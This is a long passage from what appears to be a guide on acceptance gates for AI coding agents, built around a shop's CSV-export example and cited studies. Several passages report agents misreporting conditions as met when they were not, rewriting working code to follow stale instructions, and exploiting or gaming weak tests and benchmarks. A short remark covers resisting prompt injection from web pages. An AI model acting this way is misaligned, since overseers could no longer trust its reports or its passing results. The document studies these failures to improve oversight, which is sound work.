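The files from the 25-hour Codex run are less consistent. Choi used the prompt file to freeze the target, so that the agent would not "build something impressive but wrong", but the working instructions file describes the plan as the source of truth. An agent that took this literally would have no reason to return to the prompt file if the plan was missing one of its conditions. This could be fixed by adding a sentence saying that the plan sets the order of the work and the prompt file defines what counts as finished.

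### When re-reading does not help

Re-reading an ambiguous specification does not resolve the ambiguity. "Full order history" may or may not include cancelled orders, and an evaluator may make the same wrong guess as the agent. StateAct's final gate checked results against the exact text of the task and still passed most of the flawed ones. When two readings would lead to different files, the evaluator should mark the requirement as unknown and ask the shop.

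#### Outdated text

Agents also follow instructions that have become wrong. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file that contradicted the existing code. For example, a file might specify `print` for progress messages while every existing module used the logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, in 320 runs total.

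In half the runs, the agents had only the outdated file to guide them, and 90.1% of their choices followed it. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually still followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

In the other half, the researchers added one sentence to the user's general instructions, instructing the agents to follow the existing code's conventions when code and documentation disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting old code, and all the tests passed.

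Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the model receiving the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. By the same reasoning, a specification might carry more weight if the harness inserts it as an instruction than if the agent opens it as a file, though the study did not test this.

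Xu and Wu distinguish between a rule, such as running the tests before each commit, and a description of the code, which the agent can check against the code. If the shop's specification lists a `customer_id` column in the order table and the code uses another name, the code is right. But the "full order history" is a requirement that customers get all their orders, so the code that stops at 10,000 rows has to change. The shop should therefore not generalize the study's sentence to mean that code always takes precedence over documents.

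#### Knowing a rule and obeying it

An agent can have the right text in front of it and still not follow it. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026; separate from the similarly named benchmark-building method) gave coding agents 358 real software tasks with added conditions on how to do the work. An agent might have to reproduce a bug before fixing it, stay within certain files, or report which commands it ran. The benchmark turns these conditions into a checklist, but the developer's instruction takes priority if the two differ.

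Abdo and Brom cite a result in which the agent met 70.1% of individual conditions but completed the whole checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. These figures come from the best of the 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 with the coding tool Cline. The second figure was bound to be much lower than the first because each task had almost ten items. The measure is also strict, because it counts a condition as broken even when the agent had to sacrifice it for one with higher priority. Still, the agents had received these conditions in the task itself, and no compaction deliberately removed them.

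Compliance varied with the kind of condition. Across the main 14 combinations, agents met 72% of the conditions about dependencies, 67% of those about which changes they could make, 50% of those about the order of the work and 41% of those about reporting. The figure for dependencies is the least certain, since it comes from only 49 conditions. Some agents acknowledged a condition in their final report but had not acted on it. An evaluator that accepts such a statement as evidence will wrongly count the condition as met, and Zhu and colleagues found that their model judge was more lenient about these cases than human engineers were.

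For the shop, this means that a reminder about dependencies can't replace the comparison of library lists.

### Changing the specification during a run

Sometimes the original specification needs to change. The agent may discover that a condition is impossible, or the shop may decide halfway through that the file should include refunds. Without an agreed procedure, the change ends up in a conversation or a revised plan, where it looks the same as drift.

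Abdo and Brom's workflow had no rule for changing the task list during a round of work, but the main agent added numbered amendments anyway, and the researchers approved them. In the dispute over the book figures, the agent took an ambiguous reply as permission, which shows why approval has to refer to the exact change.

#### Who approves

The agent or the evaluator may propose an amendment, but the person who approved the original, or someone they have named, has to accept the new wording. Silence or a general "go ahead" does not count as approval. The proposal should explain what the agent found, what it wants to change and what will happen if the text stays as it is. While waiting for a decision, the agent can work on milestones that the change does not affect.

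Clarifications need approval too if they change what customers receive. For example, deciding that "full order history" excludes cancelled orders would remove data from the file. The agent can usually choose a date format itself and record the choice, since no data is lost.

#### What to record

The team should keep the original specification and add numbered amendments to it, each with the old wording, the new wording, the date, the reason and the approver's name. Abdo and Brom use a decision record that also lists the rejected alternatives, the consequences, and an observable event that would make the team reconsider. For the time limit, that event could be the first customer with more than 100,000 orders.

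The approved changes then need to go into the current specification, which the harness loads at every gate. The plan, tasks and criteria must match it before work on the affected parts continues. An old summary may still contain the earlier wording, so the amendment should explicitly identify what it replaces.

Each verdict should name the versions of the specification and code it applied to. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether "gate 3 passed" refers to a file with or without refunds.

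#### Which gates to run again

A gate that passed under the old specification may not pass under the amended one. StructAgent, by Wu and colleagues, keeps a record in which each required outcome can list the other outcomes it depends on. With the same kind of list, the shop could respond to an amendment by first withdrawing the passes whose criteria come from the changed requirement, then the passes that depend on those.

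For the CSV download, the effects would differ from one amendment to the next:

| Amendment | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Include refunds | All four gates, because the contents of the file change and the refund data needs its own customer filter |
| Relax the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds | Nothing, if the code is unchanged, because an export that passed at 60 seconds also meets the new limit |
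| Tighten the limit from 60 to 30 seconds | Nothing if the recorded time was under 30 seconds. Otherwise the agent has to speed up the export and pass gates 3 and 4 again |
| Allow one named library | The dependency check, with that library on the approved list, and every gate if the agent then uses it |

When the shop tightens the time limit, it can avoid a new run only if the evaluator recorded the actual time and not just a pass. The list of dependencies has to be complete because a change like adding refunds can affect the privacy condition without changing its wording. The agent will now read from another table, and the filter that protects orders doesn't cover refunds.

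Scripts are quick to repeat, so the harness can run all of them after any amendment. The list saves more effort with slow checks, such as a person's review of the download page. If nobody is sure whether an amendment affects an earlier gate, the shop should run that gate again.

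## How well criteria written up front anticipate real failures

Running the gates again after an amendment only repeats checks that someone has already thought of. If the shop's export has a fault that nobody foresaw, the export will pass every time. A gate's value depends on how many real faults its criteria cover, and people must choose most of those criteria before seeing any finished work.

### Four ways a gate goes wrong

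A gate can let a defect through or refuse good work for four reasons, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | In the CSV example | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion covers the defect | The prices have no currency, so a customer who has paid in both euros and dollars cannot add them up | The defect escapes | Add a criterion |
| The criterion is too narrow | A test calls a function named `build_export`, but the agent chose another name | The gate refuses good work | Ask for the result and leave the method open |
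| The criterion is wrong | The file must leave out cancelled orders, although the shop wants them included | The gate accepts a faulty file and refuses a correct one | Correct the criterion with the shop's approval |
| The criterion is right, but the check misses the defect | The file must contain no other customer's orders, but the test database has only one customer | The defect escapes | Improve the check |

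### Coverage and detection

Two numbers describe how many defects escape. Coverage, c, is the share of real defects that violate at least one stated criterion. The detection rate, d, is the share of those covered defects that the check finds. Then:

share of defects caught = c × d

Suppose the export has 20 defects and 12 of them violate a criterion, so c is 0.6. If the check finds 80% of those 12, the gate catches 20 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 9.6 defects, or about 10. Of the 10 or so that remain, eight violate no criterion, and about two violate one but the check misses them.

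Better checking cannot catch the eight defects that the criteria do not cover. A perfect check would catch 12 defects, whereas raising coverage to 0.9 with the same imperfect check would catch about 14. More rounds of repair do not help either, because the agent can fix everything the gate reports and the work will still pass with those eight defects in it.

The two numbers also affect how often a gate accepts faulty work. If a milestone has k defects and the gate catches each one independently with probability cd, the milestone passes with probability (1 − cd)^k. With the values above, work with three defects passes 14% of the time, and work with one defect passes 52% of the time. A false pass therefore becomes more likely as the agent repairs the obvious faults, especially since the remaining defects are mostly ones the criteria don't cover.

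Nobody knows the total number of defects when the gate runs. Fagan could calculate the share of defects caught at Aetna only after the program had been in use for six months. Planting faults in the code gives an estimate of d but not of c, because people plant only the faults they can imagine.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) provides a rare direct measurement. The researchers judged every output of two small systems built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran automatic checks on the same outputs. One system extracted facts from conversations between doctors and patients. Three criteria caught a third of its 27 bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones. The other system wrote product descriptions, 49 of which were bad. Nine checks chosen by a program caught 49% of the bad descriptions, while four checks based on criteria the researchers had chosen caught 73%. Both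 sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but the comparison shows that a longer list of criteria does not necessarily catch more failures.

### Work that passes its tests and is still unacceptable

Work can meet ordinary criteria, such as a software project's tests, and still not be ready to merge into the project's main version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), 38% of the model's attempts passed hidden tests that the projects' developers had written for the same changes. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to merge.

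| Fault found by hand | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The core function is missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The four passing attempts account for 13 of the faults in the table. Twelve were of kinds the tests did not measure, and one was an error in the core function that the tests should have caught. Four attempts are too few for an estimate of c, but here missing criteria accounted for many more of the faults than poor detection did. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt ready. The original developers needed 1.3 hours on average for the whole task.

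Both projects have strict standards, and the reviewers were not their maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the code. METR's next study therefore used maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent's solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

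The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect differences in judgment. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

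Some of the rejected changes were hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. The tests did not cover style, but they should have detected the changes that left the problem unsolved, since that was their purpose.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. *JoyFrontBench*, which tested whole web applications, found a similar gap between high average scores and acceptable results.

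Acceptance rates look higher in ordinary use. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merged 84.3% of the changes proposed by Claude, 73.5% of those by Codex and 43% of those by Devin. People can discard a bad attempt before proposing it or ask for corrections afterwards, so the high rates are compatible with METR's result. They also suggest that many of the faults are easy to fix once someone has pointed them out.

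### Good work that the tests reject

The opposite mistake is common in published benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of its tests were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

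In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a solution that did the same job under another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. For example, a developer had fixed three mathematical errors in one change, and the tests covered all three even though the benchmark's description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

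OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set of 500, and the unaudited problems may contain more. METR's maintainers found fewer wrongful rejections: they examined 31 failed changes for 27 problems and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. Both results can be true, since an agent's solution can be wrong even when the test is unfair.

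OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. An automated filter picked out 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken, while AI agents under human supervision identified 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

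The later audit also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. There is no definitive list of the faults, but the difference suggests that agents notice missing checks less often than experienced engineers do. A team that has an agent review its criteria should still ask a person what is missing.

The rates in these audits are weak evidence about criteria for a new feature, because benchmark designers take tests that developers wrote for one solution and apply them to every other solution. Someone who writes criteria before the code exists has no solution to copy from, but can still copy details from the agent's plan.

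### How much agent-written tests catch

The audits don't show how well a check works when the specification is good. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TestSuiteBench* with 165 open-source command-line programs. For each program, they prepared a detailed specification and an average of 74 faulty copies, each violating a single stated requirement. An agent wrote a complete set of tests from the specification alone, and the researchers counted how many faulty copies the tests caught.

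If every stated requirement counts as a criterion, coverage here is 100%, because the researchers planted only faults that violate the specification. The share of faults caught therefore measures d.

| Model | Faulty copies caught | Tests that the correct program passes | Official tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
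| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The last column comes from a separate exercise in which the agents built each program from the same specification. The stronger models understood the specifications well enough to build mostly correct programs, yet their tests missed nearly half or more of the planted faults. In the earlier example with 20 defects, a detection rate of 55.5% would reduce the number caught from about 10 to about 7.

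The tests usually covered the main function and missed combinations of inputs. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and the faulty copy ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Opus 5 used two and caught it. Another program had to generate a script for one command-line environment but generated it for a different one. Opus 5 missed this fault because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands.

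Giving Sol the working program as well as the specification raised the share of faults it caught only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Increasing its reasoning from the lowest setting to a much higher one helped more, raising the share from 31.3% to 46.5% at about five times the cost. Together, tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini caught 59% of the faults, compared with 54% for Opus alone, so the models overlooked many of the same faults.

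In the same benchmark, Sol caught fewer faults when the document left requirements out. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Egashira and colleagues replaced their own specifications with that documentation, and the share of faults that Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Sol wrote fewer tests, and more of them were wrong.

Real defects may be easier to catch than these faults, which the researchers designed to be as isolated as possible. For 73% of the faults, only one official test catches the problem. A bug that breaks several functions at once would be much harder to miss. On the other hand, few projects have such complete specifications.

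### A specification audited before and after the code

A team can try to raise coverage by auditing the specification. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt. In the software, a coding tool with 717,725 lines of code, closing a panel ended the AI request running inside it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue and the panel to show the live output again when reopened. No existing test checked for this behaviour.

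An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification, then compared it with the existing code in 14 separate sessions, correcting it after each one until the last turned up no more problems. Abenhaïm then froze the specification. The agent wrote the code, fixed the errors that the compiler and tests reported, and compared the code with the frozen specification in 17 more sessions. The last two turned up no problems. A person ran the new feature only after those sessions. The job took three days and cost $2,430.

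The audits corrected 201 defects, but the specification had not foreseen all of them:

- **About 85 corrections** were to the specification itself. The first draft had missed or misdescribed these points, and the agent found them by reading the existing code. Twenty-five of the 85 are estimates, because some records were lost.
- **116 corrections** were to code that departed from the frozen specification. By that stage the document did cover these points, and the agent had failed to follow it.

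Abenhaïm does not sort the defects by type, so the paper cannot show which kinds of problem a first draft tends to miss. The number of affected files gives a rough idea of how much the draft missed. It named 110 files, and the version frozen after 14 audits named 160. The finished change touched 189, so the frozen plan missed at least 29.

The ratio of 116 to 201 does not measure coverage, because the later audits looked only for differences between code and specification and so could not find defects that the specification permitted. Those defects could be found only through use. Abenhaïm saw no bugs in the first trial or in roughly 30 later sessions. The chance of missing a bug in 30 independent sessions is about 4% if it affects one session in ten, and about 55% if it affects one in fifty.

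The number of corrections did not fall steadily. The fifth code audit led to two corrections and the eighth to 13. The fifteenth led to ten, after three audits with four each. One audit with few findings is therefore weak evidence that nothing is left to correct. This supports the rule of waiting for two audits that find nothing, though Abenhaïm froze the specification after only one.

This is a single case, reported by the developer who built the agent and whose company distributes it. Nobody tried the same task without the audits. After release, Abenhaïm also changed one interface decision. No audit against the specification could have prompted that change, because the software was working as specified.

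### What spacecraft engineers missed

Human engineers with much more time also leave out important requirements. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 387 software errors found in testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Errors that could endanger the spacecraft came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings of how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft.

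Lutz and Mikulski later examined nearly 200 serious anomalies on seven spacecraft in operation. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004), they report that the anomalies often revealed essential requirements that nobody had written down. Some came from rare events or ageing hardware, which are difficult to reproduce in testing.

These studies do not provide a human value for c, because they start from known failures and do not count the defects that good requirements prevented. They do show that careful teams keep discovering requirements during testing and after launch, so a team that spends an afternoon on its criteria should expect to do the same.

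### Criteria change when people see results

Some criteria are missing because people don't know what they want until they see an example. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners write checks for a system that extracted the names of well-known people, companies and other things from Twitter posts. As the practitioners graded the results, five of them wanted to add criteria for new kinds of mistakes and also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

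Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing more results, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. Another participant, who had to decide whether the system could list Nike if the post mentioned it only as a hashtag, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The practitioners needed criteria to grade the results, but had to grade some results before they knew what their criteria were. Both participants who graded some examples first found this useful, and one of them noticed rules that the original instructions had left out. Another participant suggested that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The shop could do this with little effort by having an agent produce a few sample files before anyone approves the criteria.

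Relaxing a criterion from "every" to "most" may correct an unrealistic rule, or it may lower the standard to match what the system produces, so the change needs approval like any other amendment.

Part of the change is also inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 before the change could be confidently distinguished from noise. But the importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. People seem to be more consistent about which qualities matter than about whether a particular piece of work has them.

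People's standards can change, so tuning a system to one round of their opinions is risky. In one study, an automatic judge trained on the first ratings selected new ideas. These appeared to score better, but the improvement disappeared after a correction for the change in standards.

Criteria also change when models write them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a training method that adds criteria as a model makes new kinds of error. The added criteria often required evidence, reproducible results, and advice that would work in practice. They also penalised unnecessary detail, a fault that becomes visible only once a model starts adding it.

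### An export that passes every gate

Suppose the shop has followed all the advice so far. All four milestones pass, and the shop finds nothing missing when it compares the result with the original request. A week after release, two customers complain.

One customer bought a mathematics poster called "=6*7", but the product name in the spreadsheet is 42 because spreadsheet programs treat text that begins with an equals sign as a formula. This is also a security problem if outside sellers can name their own products. A hostile seller could write a formula that sends the contents of other cells to an outside server when the customer clicks on it or dismisses a warning.

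The other customer lives in Tokyo and placed an order at 8 a.m. on 1 March, but the file dates it 28 February. The shop's database stores times in UTC, which is nine hours behind Tokyo. The order page converts them to each customer's local time, but the export does not.

| Gate | Why the formula passed | Why the date passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten-order download | The test products have ordinary names | The script compares order numbers only |
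| 2. Access control | The check concerns other customers' orders | The check concerns other customers' orders |
| 3. Large accounts | A CSV parser reads "=6*7" as text | The script compares order numbers only |
| 4. Page and error states | The evaluator opens the file in a spreadsheet program, but the names are still ordinary | Every test order was placed at noon UTC, which is the same date in nearly every time zone |

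A criterion that compared the file's dates with the database would not have helped, since both would show 28 February. It would also reject a file with the date the customer expects.

No criterion covers the formula, but one may cover the date. The fourth gate required the file to list the same ten orders as the page. If "the same" includes the date, that criterion covered the defect, but the test data didn't reveal it. Coverage therefore depends partly on how people read the criteria.

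A common repair is to put an apostrophe in front of any value that could be a formula. If the shop also has a test that compares product names with the database character by character, the safer file will fail it. Someone then has to loosen that criterion before the agent removes the apostrophe to make the test pass.

### Ways to find the missing criteria

#### Lists of past failures

Formulas in CSV files are a well-known danger, so a list of common export faults would probably have included them. Abdo and Brom cite research on requirements inspections in which reviewers found more faults when they used scenarios aimed at particular kinds of defect than when they used general checklists or read without guidance. The criterion "Download a product whose name starts with an equals sign" is therefore more useful than "check security".

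Lists of criteria drawn from past failures can become very long. The agent in Abenhaïm's study worked under instructions of about 250,000 characters, with hundreds of rules drawn from earlier failures. Abenhaïm also cites a 12-week project whose documents, tools and checks grew to 1.16 million lines in a similar way. Agents given many rules at once often break some of them, so it is better to turn past failures into scripts that run at the gate than to add them all to the builder's prompt. Such lists also cover only problems that someone has already had.

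#### Attacking the criteria before the work starts

Another approach is to look for bad work that would pass. *Rubricon* (2026) automates this for written answers. A model writes a deliberately weak answer that satisfies the current rubric. A reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists the answer's faults, and another model turns the valid ones into new yes-or-no criteria. The instructions warn that some faults may be specific to that answer, since adding them all would fill the rubric with irrelevant rules.

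The same exercise can expose criteria that are too narrow. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin. Each task's author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with wrong or incomplete work. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the standard one, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Cognition reports that, in its own comparison, FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. Contributors spent more than 40 hours on each task.

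The criteria still changed after all that preparation. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives a score of zero to agents that look up solutions online, and Cognition has since published version 2.0. The shop could do a much smaller round of preparation in an hour by asking a second agent for a file that meets every criterion but would still annoy a customer. This would also close some gaps before the working agent can deliberately exploit them.

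#### Exploratory testing at the gate

In exploratory testing, the evaluator uses the product without a fixed script and follows up anything odd. For the CSV download, that might mean logging in as a customer in Tokyo, ordering something with a strange name and opening the file in two spreadsheet programs. The reviewers in both METR studies also found most of their objections by looking beyond the tests, although they were reviewing code.

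The results depend on who explores and for how long. An evaluator that cannot hear will miss a wrong note in a music program however long it explores. Exploration also produces opinions, not only defects. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. The shop should compare each finding with the original request and, if the request does not settle the matter, let a person decide. Exploring for fifteen minutes at each gate is probably better than exploring for an hour at the end, because early findings can become criteria for later milestones.

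#### A new criterion after each escape

When a defect gets past the existing checks, the team can add one that would have caught it. The new check comes too late for the first failure, but it should catch the same defect if it recurs. Before their study, Abdo and Brom tried their workflow on three features of increasing difficulty and added rules for the defects they found.

The new criterion should describe the whole class of failure. Spreadsheet programs can also treat values that begin with a plus sign, a minus sign or an "@" as formulas, so a check for "=" alone would miss them. The team should also record which of the four causes let the defect through. After 20 known defects, it can roughly estimate c and d from its own work and see whether it needs more criteria or better checks.

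This depends on complaints reaching the people who maintain the criteria. The practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues mainly described comparing code with specifications when they completed a change, and much less often afterwards. A team that stops checking at release will learn about the Tokyo dates only if customer support passes the complaint on.

#### General properties

A general property can cover failures that nobody has listed. For this export, the shop could require that every value mean the same in a spreadsheet program as on the order page. This requirement covers both complaints, as well as order numbers such as 00123, which many spreadsheet programs shorten to 123.

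A property covers more failures, but the script detects them only if the test data trigger them. The script has to generate products with unusual names and orders close to midnight, and it has to open the file in a real spreadsheet program. If the property is worded so that values must look identical, the script will reject a file that shows "2026-03-01" where the page shows "1 March 2026". If the page and the export both used the same wrong time zone, their values would match and the export would pass.

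## What comparisons show about the benefit and cost of gates

The shop could keep improving its gates with more unusual product names, more test accounts and longer exploration, but each addition makes the work slower and more expensive. To judge whether a gate is worth the extra time and money, someone has to compare the same work with and without it.

Few published comparisons isolate the effect of a gate by running the same tasks with and without it and keeping everything else the same. Correlations are weaker evidence than these controlled comparisons, because teams that write good criteria may also be better in other ways. A single demonstration, in which a system's builders describe one or two runs, is weaker still, and the most detailed account of gates in a long agent run is of this kind.

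### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes the Anthropic harness in which two agents agree on a sprint contract before each stage. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would.

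Rajasekaran first paired a generator with an evaluator to design web pages. The evaluator scored each page and the generator revised it, for 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. Scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so every version is worth saving. Even the first version, made before any feedback, was noticeably better than a page made without the criteria. Part of a gate's benefit may therefore come from showing the agent the criteria, which takes almost no extra work.

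In the larger test, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making retro video games twice from the same short request, once alone and once with the full harness. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200. Anthropic reports that this was over 20 times the cost of the agent working alone. BestHub's *How Anthropic’s Harness Keeps Long‑Running AI Agents on Track* gives a consistent figure of $9 for the solo run, which it says took 20 minutes.

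| | Agent alone | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time and cost | About 20 minutes, $9 | About six hours, $200 |
| Plan | The original request | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Editors | Present, but cramped and hard to follow | Richer and better laid out, though the order of steps was still unclear |
| Play mode | Characters appeared but did not respond to the keys | The game worked, with rough physics and a wall that blocked the player |

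The harness as a whole clearly produced a better program. How much the gates contributed is unknown, because the harness also had a planner, extra design instructions and far more time. For $200, Anthropic could have run the lone agent about 22 times and kept the best result. The faults the evaluator reported are better evidence for the gates themselves. They included a logic error affecting the delete key and a mistake in the order the server matched web addresses. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the address-matching mistake had passed the unit tests (tests of single pieces of code).

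The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning before it was useful. In early runs it found real faults, judged them not serious, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. In each round, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would not have given, and changed its prompt. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. A team that copies the harness should count this tuning as part of the effort.

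#### Removing the sprints

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. The first attempt removed many parts at once and did not match the earlier results, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran switched to removing one part at a time, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the meantime.

With the new model, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and the gate after each one. The evaluator now checked the application after the build and sent back its findings. Rajasekaran also kept the planner, because without it the generator planned too little before coding and built fewer features.

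The simplified harness built a browser program for composing and mixing music in about four hours, for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments and effects lacked proper controls, although the specification explicitly called for these features. In its next report, the evaluator found that the record button changed state but captured no sound, and that users could not split clips or resize them by dragging.

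Opus 4.6 still left features half-built, and the evaluator still caught them. But the evaluator could not hear the music. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

The music run cost about 60% as much as the game maker, but the difference can't be attributed to dropping the sprints alone, because the product and the model had also changed. Removing the sprints also changed both how the work was divided and how often it was checked. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost "when the task sits beyond what the current model does reliably solo".

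Anthropic has since replaced both models. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of per-milestone gates with a single final check on Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026. In the closest recent test, from StateAct, Opus 4.8 completed slightly more tasks with a final gate than without one.

### Checks at every stage of Spec Kit

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports a controlled comparison with a smaller effect. Agents had to add 32 features, such as a way to save and resume sessions, to five open-source projects. In some runs the agent went straight to the code, and in others it first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list, as Spec Kit prescribes.

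The researchers then added checks to both versions. Before each stage, a separate step searched the project for relevant code and conventions. After each stage, another step checked the result, for example by confirming that the files named in the plan existed. After the coding stage, this step ran the project's tests. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the finished changes from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability.

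| Version | Average score | Minutes per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | 3.46 | 14.4 |
| Straight to code, with checks | 3.50 | 15.5 |
| Documents first | 3.51 | 24.0 |
| Documents first, with checks | 3.66 | 37.2 |

The documents alone raised the score by 0.05 points, even though those runs had a limit of 90 minutes instead of 40. Adding the checks raised it by another 0.15 points and took 55% more time. This second gain was statistically significant and appeared in all five projects.

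People who compared the results preferred the version without checks more often, contrary to the model's scores. In a blind test on six tasks, that version received 19 votes and the version with checks received 8, with 33 ties. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks did harm, but the votes make it doubtful that a gain of 0.15 points matters to a reader of the code. The projects' own tests could not show which version was better, since almost all of them passed in every version.

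The check after each stage, the part of the system closest to a gate, on its own raised the average score from 3.51 to 3.57 and added about seven minutes. Results varied between projects. On Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing, the agent scored highest when it went straight to the code (3.75) and lower with the documents and checks (3.44).

Taghavi and Bhavani also tried the checks without the documents on 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The success rate rose from 56.5% to 58.2%, or about five more problems solved. The checks helped most where the project's tests exercised the fault directly, and less where the fault lay deeper in the application.

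All of these runs used one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The harness approved every plan automatically, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a person at the gate. It also doesn't test the shop's arrangement, in which the agent delivers a working slice, such as the ten-order download, before starting the next.

### When the agent writes its own criteria

One possible reason for such small gains is weak checking. Another, which *SWE-Proof* tests, is that the criteria are wrong. In this controlled experiment, agents fixed real software issues and had to prove mathematically that their code satisfied a formal specification. A proof covers every input, so a gate could hardly have a stricter check.

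*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that when the agent wrote the specification, none of the three proof systems raised the share of issues solved above the baseline of 85.0%. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Some of this gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change, but the full specification still raised the share by 6.9 points more than that information alone.

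A proof detects every violation of the specification, but it doesn't check anything the specification leaves out. If the shop's agent misreads "full order history", its proof will contain the same mistake. Teams would probably gain less in practice than in the experiment, because few have a complete and correct formal specification before the code exists.

A detailed specification can still mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found that models often wrote more correct code for a set of programming problems after the researchers removed or softened parts of the description. Some of the original terms, names and constraints had led the models to wrong solutions. The problems were short, and the researchers call their study exploratory. The finding gives the shop another reason to leave the batch size out of the criteria.

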